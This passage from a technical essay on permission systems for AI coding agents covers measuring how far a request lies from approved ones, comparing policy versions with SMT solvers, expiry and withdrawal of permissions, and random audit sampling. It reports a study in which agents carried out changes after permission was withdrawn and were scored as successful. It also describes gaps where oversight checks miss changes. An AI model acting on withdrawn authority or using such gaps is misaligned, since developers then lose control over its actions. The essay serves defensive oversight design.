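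4. Blank out every place with a higher index.

The published version of 2021 sets the cut-off differently, as *waywiser* (2023) describes, at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

In a simulation of Europe with 50 samples, the average error was 0.07 inside the area, close to the 0.08 from testing, and 0.38 outside it. Disagreement among the model's 500 decision trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of real errors. The test was favourable because the simulated quantity depended entirely on climate variables given to the model.

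None of these sources applies the method to permissions, but it carries over fairly easily. In the earlier example with two features, the feature-branch push in another repository was 0.03 from an approved request, and the remote deletion was 0.86 away. If approved requests are 0.3 apart on average, the push has an index of 0.1 and the deletion has an index of 2.9. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep the push and blank out the deletion.

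The choice of test groups also matters. When Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 samples in 50 tight clusters, holding out random samples gave an error of 0.021, while holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Approvals cluster by session and project, so a designer should hold out whole sessions or projects. Another weakness is that one isolated sample makes its surroundings look covered, so a single careless approval could add a patch to the approved region. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a later version that also reports how many training points lie nearby, which would expose such a patch.

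The display should make clear that a high index means nobody knows whether the action is dangerous, not that it is. Requests have no physical location to plot on a map. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is probably the project's file tree, coloured to show approved, extrapolated and blank areas.

Shukla and colleagues let developers print Hedwig's two thresholds and its learned weights. When Hedwig reuses an earlier permission, it shows the count of past decisions behind it, such as six approvals and no denials. After each session, a summary separates the questions that Hedwig's policy required from those the language model initiated. The counts and the summary are useful to an overseer. The weights are less useful, because a rise of 0.51 in the weight on the agent's confidence doesn't show which commands will now run without a question. Shukla and colleagues have not tested any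 of these displays with users.

### Comparing two versions of the region

The last column of the developer's table needs a way to detect what changed. For written rules, a computer can do this exactly. The new rules grant new access if there is any request r for which

New(r) is true and Old(r) is false

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) checks this. AWS's tool, Zelkova, turns each policy into a logical formula about who is making a request, what they want to do and which resource it affects. A program called an SMT solver then either proves that no such request exists or finds one.

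In one example, a policy lets students read an exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The second policy allows everything the first does, but it also lets students read the class roster and lets anyone who isn't a student read the answers. These extra permissions are easy to miss because the policy looks sensible. Comparing policies can be extremely hard in the worst case, but Zelkova handles 99% of real queries in under 160 milliseconds.

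AWS offers its customers the comparison as a check for new access. *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new version omits that condition, so the check fails. A team can run the check on every proposed change and post the result for reviewers.

A revision can also tighten a policy by accident. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool for Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, that compares a new policy with the old one and classes it as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. When someone split a photo-sharing rule into three tidier ones, the tool found that owners could no longer open their own private photos. The tool translates policies into logic, and AWS proved that this translation is correct. The proof is worthwhile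 because small mistakes in such a translation can silently make the answers wrong, and testing alone rarely catches them (Torlak, 2026, *SymCert*).

This method would suit the coding agent's push rules. Suppose the old rule allows pushes to branches whose names begin with `feature/`, and the new one allows pushes to any branch except those beginning with `release/`. The solver would find a request that only the new rule allows, perhaps a push to `main`, and the developer could read it as an example. AWS already uses Cedar to control agents' tool calls. Its software can draft rules from plain English and check whether they are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

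The comparison covers only what the rules specify. If both versions contain `python:*`, the check finds no new access, even if the script that Python runs has changed completely.

A neural classifier has no statements to translate, so the comparison has to cover the whole calculation. *SimCert* (2026) gives the usual definition for two networks f and f′: |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every input x in some range. Researchers can sometimes prove this for a network and a compressed copy, because the two have nearly the same weights. Teuber, Kern and colleagues found in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) that reasoning about the differences is efficient for some kinds of equivalence but not for others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still compare verification tools on size and speed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

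A permission classifier based on a language model is much harder to verify. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, and the inputs are text, with no simple range to search. Most combinations of numbers that a solver could try would not correspond to any real request. Even a proof that the old and new networks' scores never differ by more than 0.01 might not be enough. If the agent acts alone above a score of 0.80, one network could score a request at 0.795 and the other at 0.805, so only the second would let the agent act alone.

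The difficulty of comparing old and new versions of a classifier depends on its size, and Hedwig's is small enough to compare. Its score rises with a weighted sum of 13 numbers, and a score of 0.20 corresponds to a sum of −1.39. A computer can almost instantly find inputs that score above 0.20 with the new weights and below it with the old ones, because this is a small linear problem. But the answer would be a list of 13 numbers, and someone would have to work out what sort of command it describes.

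For larger classifiers, the fixed pool of test requests described earlier is the practical substitute for an exact comparison. If none of 1,000 requests is newly allowed after an update, probably fewer than 0.3% of similar requests are, but the test could still miss a rare and serious change. If the classifier can only add questions within written rules, the exact comparison still applies to those rules.

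### Enlarging the region on purpose

Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the blank parts of their map to choose where to sample next. A permission system could similarly collect questions about blank areas and ask the developer at a quiet moment, before the agent needs the answers. For example, it could ask, "May I delete remote branches that are already merged and that you created?" The answer would cover more cases than approval of a single command.

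Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than real verdicts. In Yan's study, only about 75% of outcomes matched the preferences people had stated beforehand, even in the group that approved every action. The agent should therefore still ask for approval in the first few real cases. The upper bound for feature-branch pushes also falls slowly. The developer would have to approve 34 more in a row to bring it down from 34% to 10%.

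### Expiry and withdrawal

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memories, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually with no mechanism to detect the lapse. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority. The simplest remedy is an expiry date. A permission could also end with the task or project that prompted it, or after a set number of uses. When a permission expires, the agent goes back to asking, and the old verdicts stay in the record as background. For a developer with five rules that each last a month, renewal takes about five questions a month.

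Withdrawing permission has to take effect immediately. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), five language models handled simulated customer-service tasks such as changing an address or cancelling an order. When permission was withdrawn just before the first change, the agents made the change anyway in 13 of 15 runs, and the benchmark scored all 13 as successes. When the system checked permission again at the moment of the change, none went through. Models that saw a notice of the withdrawal earlier in the task stopped by themselves, so the fault lay in when the system checked permission.

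Another gap concerns work already in progress. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a second agent may continue a job after the first has changed its plan, and that a message can stay in the queue after the approval to send it has ended.

A permission can also go stale without anyone withdrawing it. Suppose the developer approves deleting the branch `fix-1`, and a colleague adds a day's work to it before the agent acts. The approval still stands, but the developer gave it before the branch contained that work. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) treats withdrawal and staleness as separate conditions. Each grant records the version of the permission and the version of the thing it applies to, and the system checks both when the agent acts.

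When a predictor learns permissions from a record of approvals, deleting a few approvals doesn't reliably shrink its region, because the remaining ones may still lead it to the same answer. Hedwig therefore needs a separate rule for revoking trust. A developer can revoke trust in one topic, such as changes to an interface that other programs use, and Hedwig then asks about every such change.

### After the agent, its tools or its surroundings change

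The region can grow without anyone changing the rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. It recommends fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool, changes a tool's inputs or lets the agent hand work to another agent. It also lists a change of model or prompt as one reason to revoke permissions.

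*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* also describes five security advisories in which an approval remained in force after something it depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry, had changed. The coding agent's 600 approved test runs are vulnerable to the same problem. Binding the approval to the exact contents of every test file would prevent it, but the agent would have to ask for approval again after almost every edit. Binding it to the test command, its configuration and the list of outside packages would catch fewer changes but cause far fewer prompts.

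After a model upgrade, the old verdicts still have value because they record what the developer thought of those actions, but someone has to recalculate the novelty estimates and familiarity scores. It would be reasonable to keep the written rules, suspend anything that depends on prediction, and run the test requests again.

### Fewer questions, less evidence

Once the agent stops asking about source edits, the developer stops approving or refusing them. The record stays at 290 approvals out of 300, even if the developer moves to a medical project and would now refuse one edit in five. Hedwig has this problem because it updates its weights only after a developer's decision, so it learns nothing from the actions it takes without asking.

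Counting silence as approval would be worse. After 3,000 edits without a complaint, the record would show 3,290 approvals out of 3,300, and the upper bound on the refusal rate would fall from 5.6% to 0.5%, although nobody had looked at any of the new edits.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to keep asking the developer about a random sample of its edits. If it makes 300 edits per 1,000 requests and asks about a tenth of them, the developer answers 30 extra questions. Suppose four or more refusals among those 30 trigger a review. If the true refusal rate rises from 3.3% to 20%, this rule will trigger a review about 88% of the time, compared with about 2% if the rate hasn't changed. The sample has to be random because asking only about doubtful cases would reveal little about the edits the agent considers safe.

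A developer who sees 30 requests instead of 300 might also read them more carefully. But nearly all of the 30 will be harmless, so it would still be worth planting a few dangerous ones among them.
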